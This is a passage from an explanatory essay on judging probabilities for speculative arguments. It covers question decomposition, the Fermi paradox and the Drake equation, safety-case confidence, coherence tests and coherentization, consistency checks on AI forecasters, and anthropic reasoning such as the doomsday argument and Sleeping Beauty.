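Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, though the gain was statistically significant for only three. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small quantities. For the large quantities, dividing one error ratio by the other gives a substantial median improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as about twentyfold because they subtracted one ratio from the other.

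People are very poor at judging huge numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that one of Armstrong's earlier articles printed 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that later authors repeated the figure without questioning it. Splitting a question helps when it replaces a huge number with parts that people know better. It failed badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people were as unsure of the parts as of the total, and their errors were not independent.

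Errors in the same direction compound quickly. If two steps are each given a probability 20% too high, the product is 44% too high, and with six such steps it is about three times what it should be. Independent errors partly cancel. Six independent errors of about 10% each typically put the product off by about 25%, while six 10% errors in the same direction make it 77% too high or 47% too low. A reader who is pessimistic about technology will probably err in the same direction at every step of an argument about it, which is the worst case.

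Instead of breaking a claim into a chain of necessary steps, a researcher can use the law of total probability. This means estimating how likely the claim is with and without some related event, then averaging the two estimates, weighted by the probability that the event does or doesn't happen. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how the random error in such an average depends on the errors in its parts. For example, if the event is as likely as not and each of the two conditional estimates is typically off by 0.1, the average is typically off by only 0.07, provided the errors are independent.

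*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* tested this kind of splitting with graduate business students, who answered 32 general-knowledge questions in two experiments. Their estimates were more accurate when they split the question than when they gave a probability directly, and more consistent when they repeated the questionnaire. But averaging two conditional probabilities can't drive the answer towards zero the way multiplying many stages can, so the result offers little support for Silver's kind of calculation.

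For that kind, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found hardly any direct evidence either way. It quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research in which most of the successes came from forecasting time series, such as sales, by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. The review also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering so many questions tires people. In one experiment on compound probabilities, untrained forecasters did about as well judging the whole directly as judging the parts and combining them.

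The evidence favours multiplying when people know more about the steps than about the conclusion and have separate grounds for each step. For most speculative arguments, the product is better used to find which step readers disagree about. If two readers reach 0.4 and 0.004, and their numbers differ mainly at step three, they can focus their discussion on that step.

### Why single numbers can mislead

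A product can mislead even if every factor is a fair best guess. One example concerns alien civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a modest chance of intelligent life around each would imply many civilisations, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox.

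People often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable. L is how many years a civilisation stays detectable.

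Most authors use one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this creates the paradox, because it treats each guess as certain. Suppose, for example, that a galaxy has a billion habitable planets, and that a civilisation appears on a planet if life starts and then becomes intelligent. For each of these two steps, scientists think the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, and learning the chance for one step would tell them nothing about the other.

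| Chances of the two steps | Probability of this case | Expected number of civilisations | Chance that the galaxy is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 1,000 | almost 0 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Both 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 0.00001 | almost 1 |

The average number of civilisations is about 250, and nearly all of that comes from the first row. Yet the probability that the galaxy is empty is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.25, or about 0.70. Someone who used the average chance for each step would also expect 250 civilisations, but would put the probability of an empty galaxy at about e^−250, which is practically zero.

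Both calculations give the right average, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But the average doesn't show how the possibilities are spread out, which we need to know to judge whether the galaxy is empty.

Sandberg and colleagues give a similar example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With 100 billion stars, the best guesses imply 100 civilisations and a chance of about 4 in 10^44 that there are none. Including the uncertainty raises the chance of an empty galaxy to 21%.

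They then applied this to the real equation in two ways. First they drew each factor at random from values that other authors had published. N had a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million, but in 30% of the draws it was below 1, and they treat that share as roughly the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Next they used their own ranges for each factor. N then had a median of 0.32 and a mean of 27 million, and the chance of being alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking into account the absence of any sign of aliens raises both chances of being alone.

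If this is right, nobody needs a special explanation for the silence, such as a rule that civilisations always destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues found that the silence mostly lowers the estimate of how often life starts, because that is the most uncertain factor, and has little effect on the estimate of how long civilisations last. The silence is therefore only weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) reports a partly similar pattern from a simulation with 100,000 combinations of parameters. In the combinations that fit the silence, life tended to take more than a billion years to emerge and develop intelligence, but extinctions of all life on a planet also tended to be frequent.

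Critics of the 2018 calculation mainly object that it depends on an enormous range for one factor. Sandberg and colleagues' distribution for how often life starts on a habitable planet has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which they base on how little anyone knows about the chemistry. Because a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be as small as you like, widening its range mostly adds possibilities in which life is rare. Even uncertainty about whether life could start in additional ways can make life look less likely.

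The results depend heavily on that one range. If life instead starts on between 1% and 100% of habitable planets, with equal probability for each power of ten, and the other ranges stay the same, the chance of being alone in the galaxy falls from 52% to about 20%. The chance of being alone in the observable universe falls from 38% to zero, because even with every factor at its lowest value, N is 10^−7 for this galaxy, and at that rate there are far too many other galaxies for all of them to be empty.

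A range that narrow needs a defence too. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had argued from the early appearance of life on Earth that, with 95% confidence, life starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that they started from a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal intervals between 0 and 1. This nearly rules out tiny values in advance, although it looks neutral. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) points out that it gives a fraction below 10^−50 a probability of only 10^−50. The same paper questions whether the factors are independent.

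Sandberg and colleagues are right that single best guesses hide the chance that our galaxy is empty, and a 20% chance is still enough to make our galaxy's silence unsurprising. Their figure for the observable universe is much less secure because it relies on a judgement about chemistry that nobody can yet test. Replacing single numbers with ranges removes one kind of false confidence, but the result still depends on which ranges people choose.

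### Calculating confidence in safety arguments

Engineers face a practical version of this problem. A regulator may require a company to present a safety case before it operates a dangerous system. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in the whole argument from confidence in its parts.

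According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2017) found that these proposed methods can give implausible results, and concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone should rely on them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

A formula that looks reasonable can still mislead, because it can only be right for arguments with the structure it assumes. Suppose a safety argument has six necessary steps, and a method averages the confidence in them. If five steps have a confidence of 0.99 and evidence shows that the sixth is false, the average is still 0.83, although the argument fails. Multiplying would correctly give zero here, but it would give a misleadingly low number if some of the steps were backups for one another.

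In a newer method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), engineers first make the argument as close as possible to a valid proof and record every doubt about it, called a defeater, along with how they dealt with it. Only then do they estimate probabilities. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method, expect that Graydon and Holloway's negative findings do not apply to it. Putting the logic first should prevent failures like the one with the average, since a step known to be false would have stopped the calculation. But their expectation still needs the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for, which would mean comparing the calculated confidence with how often systems later proved safe. Engineers can do this for equipment with a long service record, but nobody can do it for arguments about human extinction.

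## Can consistency tests stand in for observation?

We have no record of past human extinctions against which to check a probability of extinction, but we can check it against other probabilities given by the same person. A person's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability, and testing for coherence requires no knowledge of the subject.

### Three tests

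Suppose Ben has been reading about the Fermi paradox, and over a few weeks a friend asks him questions about the galaxy.

- The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Ben gives 0.6 to life existing somewhere else in the galaxy. A week later he gives 0.5 to Earth being the only planet in the galaxy with life. These add up to 1.1.
- A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Ben gives 0.2 to another civilisation having sent out radio signals, and 0.3 to another civilisation having sent out radio signals and then destroyed itself. This is the conjunction fallacy.
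- A conditional probability must equal the ratio that defines it. Ben gives 0.6 to life elsewhere and 0.45 to intelligent life elsewhere. So the probability that some of the life is intelligent, if there is any, must be 0.45 / 0.6, or 0.75. Ben says 0.5.

In each case at least one of Ben's numbers is wrong, and his friend can know this without learning anything about aliens. The rules hold whatever the facts are. Either there is life elsewhere or there isn't, so exactly one of the first two claims is true.

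Bets make the mistake easier to see. If Ben takes his probabilities as fair prices, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is life elsewhere, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. He has then spent $1.10 on two tickets that will pay exactly $1 between them, so he loses 10 cents either way, even if nobody ever finds out which ticket won. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit in this way if and only if the numbers break the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies the theorem to AI language models and describes how a computer can check a whole set of answers at once.

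A reader can apply the third test to a long argument whose conclusion is that every step is true. The reader estimates the probability of the conclusion directly, then compares it with the product of the steps' probabilities. Superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's argument about AI gave different answers with the two methods.

### Moving to the nearest coherent set

Finding an inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. One response, called coherentization, is to change all the numbers as little as possible until they are consistent. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example with four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. An analyst gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, which is the nearest set that adds up to 1, measured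 by ordinary geometric distance.

This change helps a little whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose we score the analyst by adding the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others. If the third hypothesis is true, the total falls from 0.58 to 0.57. If the first is true, it falls from 0.98 to 0.97. The drop is always 0.01 because it equals the square of the distance moved. *Probability Contracts* (2026) cites a general theorem of this kind, proved in 2009, as a classical justification for coherent forecasts.

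The guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error of each forecast. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the right values were 0.50 and 0.40, this correction improves both forecasts. If they were 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast worse, because that forecast was already exactly right.

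The repair also assumes that the list of hypotheses is complete. Someone might give four explanations a probability of 0.2 each because there could be a fifth that nobody has thought of. Raising each to 0.25 would make the probabilities sum to 1, but it would ignore that reasonable doubt. Adding "something else" to the list before the repair avoids this, though people tend to give it too little probability, as they did with the fault trees.

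### A trial with intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested coherentization in an experiment on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that the US and British governments recommend to their intelligence analysts. An analyst using ACH draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and favours the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. A hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though almost no evidence supports the second.

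The researchers randomly assigned 50 British analysts to two groups of 25. One group had just been trained in ACH and had to use it, while the other could use any approach. The analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

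Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 people, so the two articles report one trial. The table combines their results. Effect sizes are in standard deviations (SD) for averages and φ for counts. φ is 0 when the group and the result are unrelated and 1 when the link is perfect.

| Measure | ACH group | Other group | Effect size |
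|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 | 0.45 SD |
| Average error in a probability | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.43 SD |
| Correlation between ratings of the evidence's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1.59 SD |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 | φ = 0.60 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | φ = 0.43 |
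| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | φ = 0.03 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts better at judging which evidence mattered, but no better at reaching the right answer. Analysts who used it were slightly less coherent and less accurate than the others, although the groups were so small that both differences could easily be due to chance. ACH may have failed to help partly because it has no step for using the population shares. Most of the ACH group also departed from the method, and only 5 of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, so the trial tests ACH as analysts use it rather than as its designers intended.

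Both groups failed the simplest coherence test badly. When Mandel and colleagues asked only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to about 1, as they should. When they asked about four tribes, the probabilities added up to more than 1.5. The engineer made the same mistake with the bridge.

Coherentization cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, an improvement of 0.96 standard deviations. Averaging the coherentized answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further to 0.09, and averaging groups of three achieved most of that further gain.

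These gains are less impressive than they look. Mandel and colleagues also coherentized random numbers, and the error fell from 0.33 to 0.21. Much of the improvement comes simply from getting the numbers into the right range. Someone who gave every tribe 0.25 would be perfectly coherent, would have learned nothing from the evidence, and would have an average error of 0.135. That beats the typical analyst's repaired answers. (Dividing each analyst's numbers by their total, a simpler repair, brought the error to 0.13, about the same as knowing nothing.)

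Averaging the analysts' answers gave an error of 0.09, clearly below 0.135. Larger groups of analysts also came closer to the right order of the four tribes, which didn't happen with random numbers. So the analysts did know something, but their individual answers were so noisy that it only showed when the researchers combined them. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts didn't improve the results further.

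### Drawing the argument as a network

Coherentization repairs probabilities after people have given them. Software can instead prevent many of the inconsistencies by combining the probabilities in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each claim is a point and an arrow runs from each claim to any claim that depends directly on it. The user enters a probability for each claim given the claims that point to it, and the software calculates the other probabilities.

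*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020) illustrates this with a traveller who may be delayed by traffic or rain. Traffic has a probability of 0.4 and causes a delay 90% of the time when it is the only problem. Rain has a probability of 0.8 and causes a delay 60% of the time on its own. If the two act independently and nothing else causes delays, the probability of a delay is 0.67. If the traveller is late, the probability that there was traffic rises from 0.40 to 0.57. If we then learn that it rained, the probability of traffic falls to 0.52, because the rain accounts for some of the delay. People find this last adjustment hard to make unaided, but the software makes it automatically.

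The same article reports an experiment with BARD, a program that teaches beginners to build such networks. In the experiment, 59 people worked on three problems resembling intelligence analysis. Of these, 29 used BARD, and 30 wrote their answers in a blank document after general training in reasoning about probability. The BARD users earned 48% of the available marks and the others 32%, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. On the questions that asked directly for probabilities and similar answers, the BARD users earned 48% and the others 20%, a difference of 1.62 standard deviations. The BARD users had three and a half hours of training and the others had one and a half, which may explain some of the difference.

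A second experiment, *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), randomly assigned 256 people to work either in teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks, the teams beat the individuals on three problems by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations. These differences are very large for this kind of research, but they combine the effects of the software and of working in a team, and about half the participants in each group dropped out. The first experiment compared individuals with individuals, so it is better evidence that the software itself helps.

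We can't learn much about speculative arguments from either experiment, because the problems in the team experiment stated the probabilities people needed, and the earlier experiment used two of the same problems. BARD can stop people from combining their beliefs badly, as the participants in the snail experiments did, but if someone enters a bad guess about other universes, BARD will still calculate accurately from that guess.

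### Consistency and accuracy in AI forecasters

The link between consistency and accuracy is easier to study in AI forecasters than in people, because researchers can ask an AI model thousands of related questions without letting it see its earlier answers. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using consistency checks to test AI models when nobody knows the right answers. They found that GPT-4, then a leading model, failed simple checks such as the negation check.

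Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight AI models, and measured each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. One set of questions came from prediction websites and another from news articles. A correlation near 1 in this table means that less consistent forecasters were reliably less accurate.

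| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conjunction and its parts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability and its ratio | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities did best, perhaps because it is hard to pass without understanding how two events are related. A forecaster can easily pass the check on negation by subtracting the first answer from 1 to get the second, or by answering 50% to every question.

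These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and they partly reflect the tendency of better models to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's error rate on a general knowledge exam also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 for the two sets. By the measure in the table, consistency predicted the Brier score only slightly better than the exam did, although a second measure of inconsistency gave stronger correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

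They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. It then passed more of the checks they had adjusted it to pass, but it did not reliably do better on other checks or forecast more accurately.

Some newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, using questions whose exact answers were mostly known. Three were persistently incoherent even after allowing for random variation in their answers, and models that reasoned at greater length were no more coherent. Some of the inconsistency may come from how researchers collect the answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that one model's probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

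The most successful repair so far is by Yuan and colleagues (November 2026). They gave GPT-5.1 a search engine and had it forecast real events, along with related events written by an AI model. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a related group, and the reasons for each, and produce new forecasts. They tested this method on 1,587 questions and compared it with others.

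| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency among rival outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model and coherentization both removed every inconsistency, but the model made the forecasts worse and coherentization improved accuracy only a little. The trained model left some inconsistencies and improved accuracy most, though its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% when the researchers withheld the reasons. So an inconsistency seems most useful as a sign to compare the reasons behind two estimates. Ben would probably learn more by asking why he gave 0.6 one week and 0.5 the next than by changing the numbers to 0.55 and 0.45.

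### From questions with answers to questions without

An inconsistency proves that there is an error and gives a minimum for its size. Ben's first two probabilities added up to 1.1, so together they must be off by at least 0.1. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) derives minimums of this kind for a forecaster's calibration error, which is the mismatch between the forecaster's confidence and the share of forecasts that come true. This reasoning works as well for claims about other universes as it does for election forecasts.

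Passing a consistency test doesn't limit how wrong someone can be. A reader who gives 0.99 to the existence of other universes and 0.01 to their absence passes the negation test, and so does a reader who gives 0.01 and 0.99, but they can't both be close to right. Someone who starts from one false premise and carefully works out its consequences can be coherent about an entire subject and wrong about all of it. Such a person may be especially hard to catch, since their answers will all agree. *Probability Contracts* separates the disagreement between a model's answers from the error those answers share, and a consistency test can detect only the disagreement.

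Anyone who treats a coherent set of probabilities as likely to be accurate is therefore assuming that consistency goes with accuracy on uncheckable questions, as it does on the checkable ones where researchers have measured the link. But much of that measured correlation may arise because forecasters who understand a subject, such as elections or prices, tend to be both accurate and consistent about it. On questions about the end of humanity, people may be consistent mainly because they are careful with arithmetic or have spent years making their views fit together, and neither would make them accurate.

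Results from Paleka and colleagues suggest that the link is fragile even among checkable questions. The correlation for the negation check was 0.60 on questions from prediction websites but −0.36 on questions from news articles, though both sets covered events in the same few months of 2024. The check on conditional probabilities held up much better, so it is the most promising one for speculative arguments. But nobody has shown that it holds up over decades or for claims that aren't forecasts.

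Researchers could test part of the assumption by measuring the correlation on questions that take a month, a year and five years to settle. Paleka and colleagues have made a start by writing 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will be settled by 2028. If the correlation weakened as questions took longer to settle, that would be a good reason not to rely on it for the distant future. If it stayed strong, a reader would still have to assume that it holds for questions too far in the future for anyone to settle.

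## What did the disputes over anthropic reasoning bring to light?

Two people can have coherent probabilities and agree about every known threat to humanity, yet one can give a 1% probability that humanity will die out early and the other 91%. This can happen when they disagree about what to infer from the fact that they exist and were born when they were. Philosophers call such inferences anthropic reasoning.

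### Evidence that depends on an observer

A selection effect is a bias in evidence that comes from how the evidence, or its observer, came to be there. Bostrom gives the example of someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net can't hold smaller fish, the catch isn't evidence about whether there are any. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt in the US presidential election, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, and many poor people, who strongly supported Roosevelt, had neither a phone nor a car.

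Evidence can also be biased because somebody has to exist to collect it. For example, if intelligent life was likely to arise somewhere, its evolution on Earth doesn't show whether it evolves easily on similar planets. Even if only one such planet in a trillion had intelligent life, people would still find themselves on a planet that did. Bostrom adds that asking every intelligent species whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet wouldn't help, because they would all say yes.

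### The doomsday argument

According to Milan Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the physicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

Suppose an urn contains either 10 or 1,000 balls, numbered from 1, with equal probability, and someone draws number 7 at random. The chance of drawing that number is 1 in 10 if the urn has 10 balls and 1 in 1,000 if it has 1,000, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it has only 10 rises from 0.5 to about 0.99.

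The doomsday argument treats a person's place in the order of births like the number on the ball. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today is roughly the 100 billionth human. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that a reader who has considered wars, diseases and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 1%. The chance of being the 100 billionth human is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. The first chance is 1,000 times as large, so the odds on the smaller total go from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and its probability rises to about 91%.

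Gott's version needs no starting probability. A human chosen at random has a 95% chance of being outside the first 5% of all humans who will ever live. If the 100 billionth human is outside the first 5%, there will be fewer than 2 trillion humans in total.

Both versions assume that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their reference class, which is the group they count themselves as belonging to. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption. Without it, a birth rank of 100 billion is compatible with both totals and doesn't favour either.

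### An assumption that cancels the argument

Many critics of the doomsday argument also adopt the self-indication assumption, which is that people should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. They reason that a larger population gives any particular person more chances to be in it.

If each hypothesis gains probability in proportion to its population, the odds on a total of 200 billion humans rather than 200 trillion fall by a factor of 1,000, from 1:99 to 1:99,000. The birth rank then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which returns them to 1:99, a probability of exactly 1%. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, credit the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first making this argument in 1992, and others with showing that the cancellation is exact.

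Bostrom objects to the self-indication assumption with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In 2100, physicists have two equally plausible theories. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true.

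The physicist Ken Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally probable, but he suggests that a theory may deserve a lower starting probability the larger the universe it proposes. Bostrom and Ćirković reply with a sequel in which the theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. The philosopher bets on the theory with more observers and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, but the philosopher started out so confident that the other theory still gets a probability of only one in a million, so the philosopher makes the same bet again.

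The philosopher looks foolish partly because Bostrom and Ćirković chose how the experiment came out. Suppose that both theories are equally likely and that every civilisation has a philosopher who makes this bet. If the theory with more observers is true, there are a trillion times as many philosophers and they all win; otherwise they all lose. So the bet has an even chance of losing if we count possible universes, but almost always wins if we count the philosophers in them. The story doesn't show which we should count.

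The exact cancellation also requires both assumptions to count the same people. If self-indication counts every observer in an enormous universe, 200 trillion extra humans hardly change the total, so self-indication gives hardly any boost. If self-sampling also counts only humans, the probability returns to nearly 91%. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) offers a version of the doomsday argument that he says gives the same result with or without self-indication. It puts the risk of a global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century.

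### Who belongs in the reference class?

The drawback of the self-sampling assumption is that its results depend on which reference class someone chooses. If the class contains all humans, the probability that humanity stops at 200 billion people rather than reaching 200 trillion is 91%. If it contains only people born before 2100, it will probably have the same number of members in either case, so the probability stays at 1%. The choice also affects what the argument predicts. If people's descendants change so much that they no longer belong to the class, the class could end without anyone dying out.

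Bostrom concludes that a person's reference class can depend on what that person knows at the time. He considers the doomsday argument inconclusive because it relies on a reference class that people are free to reject.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think the problem is only apparent. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you, drawn at random, are that person. If M observers exist and each has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, the product is Mε × 1/M. The M cancels, leaving ε, so your existence doesn't favour a universe with more observers, and the presumptuous philosopher is wrong.

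The doomsday argument survives, because only one human can have your birth rank. The probability that this person has your memories is ε however many humans there are, and the probability of drawing that person is 1/N, where N is the total number of humans. Brewer and colleagues show that the argument also works for wider classes. Someone who uses the whole genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens* gets the same kind of result for that larger group and can convert between the two results using the share of the genus that belongs to our species.

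Brewer and colleagues add the condition that the reference class must be at least as large as the group in question, which rules out the class of people born before 2100. With a smaller class the factor of 1/N disappears, and they reject this because it can bring back the presumptuous philosopher's conclusions. But critics of the doomsday argument want the factor to disappear. One of these critics is the statistician Radford Neal, whose 2006 method Brewer and colleagues adapted. Brewer and colleagues give good reasons to think that the choice among large classes matters little, but the choice between a large class and a small one still makes the difference between 91% and 1%.

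### Replacing people with balls

One way to check an anthropic argument is to replace the people in it with objects. *Antropocentric Bias* does this with a thought experiment about which of two groups a person belongs to. In the new version, someone has a green ball from one of two groups of balls, and it seems more likely to have come from the group with more green balls. The intuition is the same as for people, so it doesn't depend on anything special about observers.

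This check shows that the doomsday argument's arithmetic is ordinary and that a single draw can be strong evidence. But the argument is still open to doubt, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the ball was chosen. Suppose again that the urn contains either balls 1 to 10 or balls 1 to 1,000. If someone draws a ball at random and it is number 7, the urn probably has only 10 balls. If someone instead decides in advance to look for number 7 and finds it, this is no evidence of how many balls there are, because number 7 would be there either way.

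In both cases the evidence is that ball 7 is in the urn, but someone picked it by a different procedure in each. Nobody picked the person who is reasoning about doomsday, so we can't use the urn to tell which procedure is the right model. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* describes self-sampling as the claim that statistics works in essentially the same way for observers as for balls in an urn, which an opponent would deny.

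### Cases with a known answer

Another check is to apply the same reasoning to a question people already know the answer to. Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell. She has read about Wales and the United States but doesn't know how many people live in either. If she starts out thinking every division of people between the two is equally likely, her probability that Wales has the larger population should rise from 1/2 to 3/4 when she learns that she is Welsh.

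Alice would be wrong, since the US has about a hundred times as many people as her country does. But if everyone in both countries guessed that their own was larger, about 99% of them would be right. Brewer and colleagues point out that any statistical method occasionally gets misleading data, as happens in Alice's case.

The case is good evidence that it can be reasonable to treat oneself as typical. But it can't settle the dispute about doomsday, because the combined population of the two countries can be the same under every hypothesis, and then the self-indication assumption makes no difference.

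The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki used a case in which the number of observers does vary. Suppose scientists work out that there is an even chance of intelligent life in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if it exists there are a trillion Jovians. On the self-sampling assumption, people should then be more than 99% sure, without looking at Jupiter, that there are no Jovians, because otherwise a typical observer in the solar system would be a Jovian. Adding the self-indication assumption restores the even chance.

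*The Noonday Argument* (2021) similarly notes that the doomsday argument is a presumptuous philosopher problem in the opposite direction, since it makes people extremely certain about distant things they have never observed. Anyone who finds the conclusion about Jupiter absurd therefore has a reason to distrust the same step in the doomsday argument. A defender can still accept both conclusions, though, and searching Jupiter would only show whether there were Jovians, not how probable they had been before the search.

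Gott's version does worse than Leslie's on known cases. His rule implies that anything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, asks why the rule has seemed to predict some durations well if it is wrong. The rule would be right half the time for someone who met many things at random points in their existence. But it also gives a person of 100 an even chance of reaching 200, which is clearly wrong because people know how long humans live. Leslie's version avoids this problem by starting from a probability that can include such knowledge. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) notes that Neal's method cancels Leslie's argument but may not cancel Gott's.

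### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga brought a small version of the same dispute to wide attention in 2000. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

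Some philosophers, called halfers, answer 1/2. They argue that the coin is fair and that Beauty learns nothing new by waking, since she always knew she would. Elga and other thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

The positions closely match the two views of doomsday. Heads leads to fewer wakings, just as an early end leads to fewer people, and learning that today is Monday is like learning that one was born early. David Lewis, the best-known halfer, held that Beauty should raise her probability of heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

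| Reasoner | Probability of the smaller number at the start | After existing or waking | After learning that one is early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday, self-sampling only | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Doomsday, with self-indication | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Sleeping Beauty, Lewis | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Sleeping Beauty, Elga | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lewis's answer has an odd consequence. The researchers don't need to know how the coin landed until Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday night. Once told that it was Monday, Beauty would then assign a probability of 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet.

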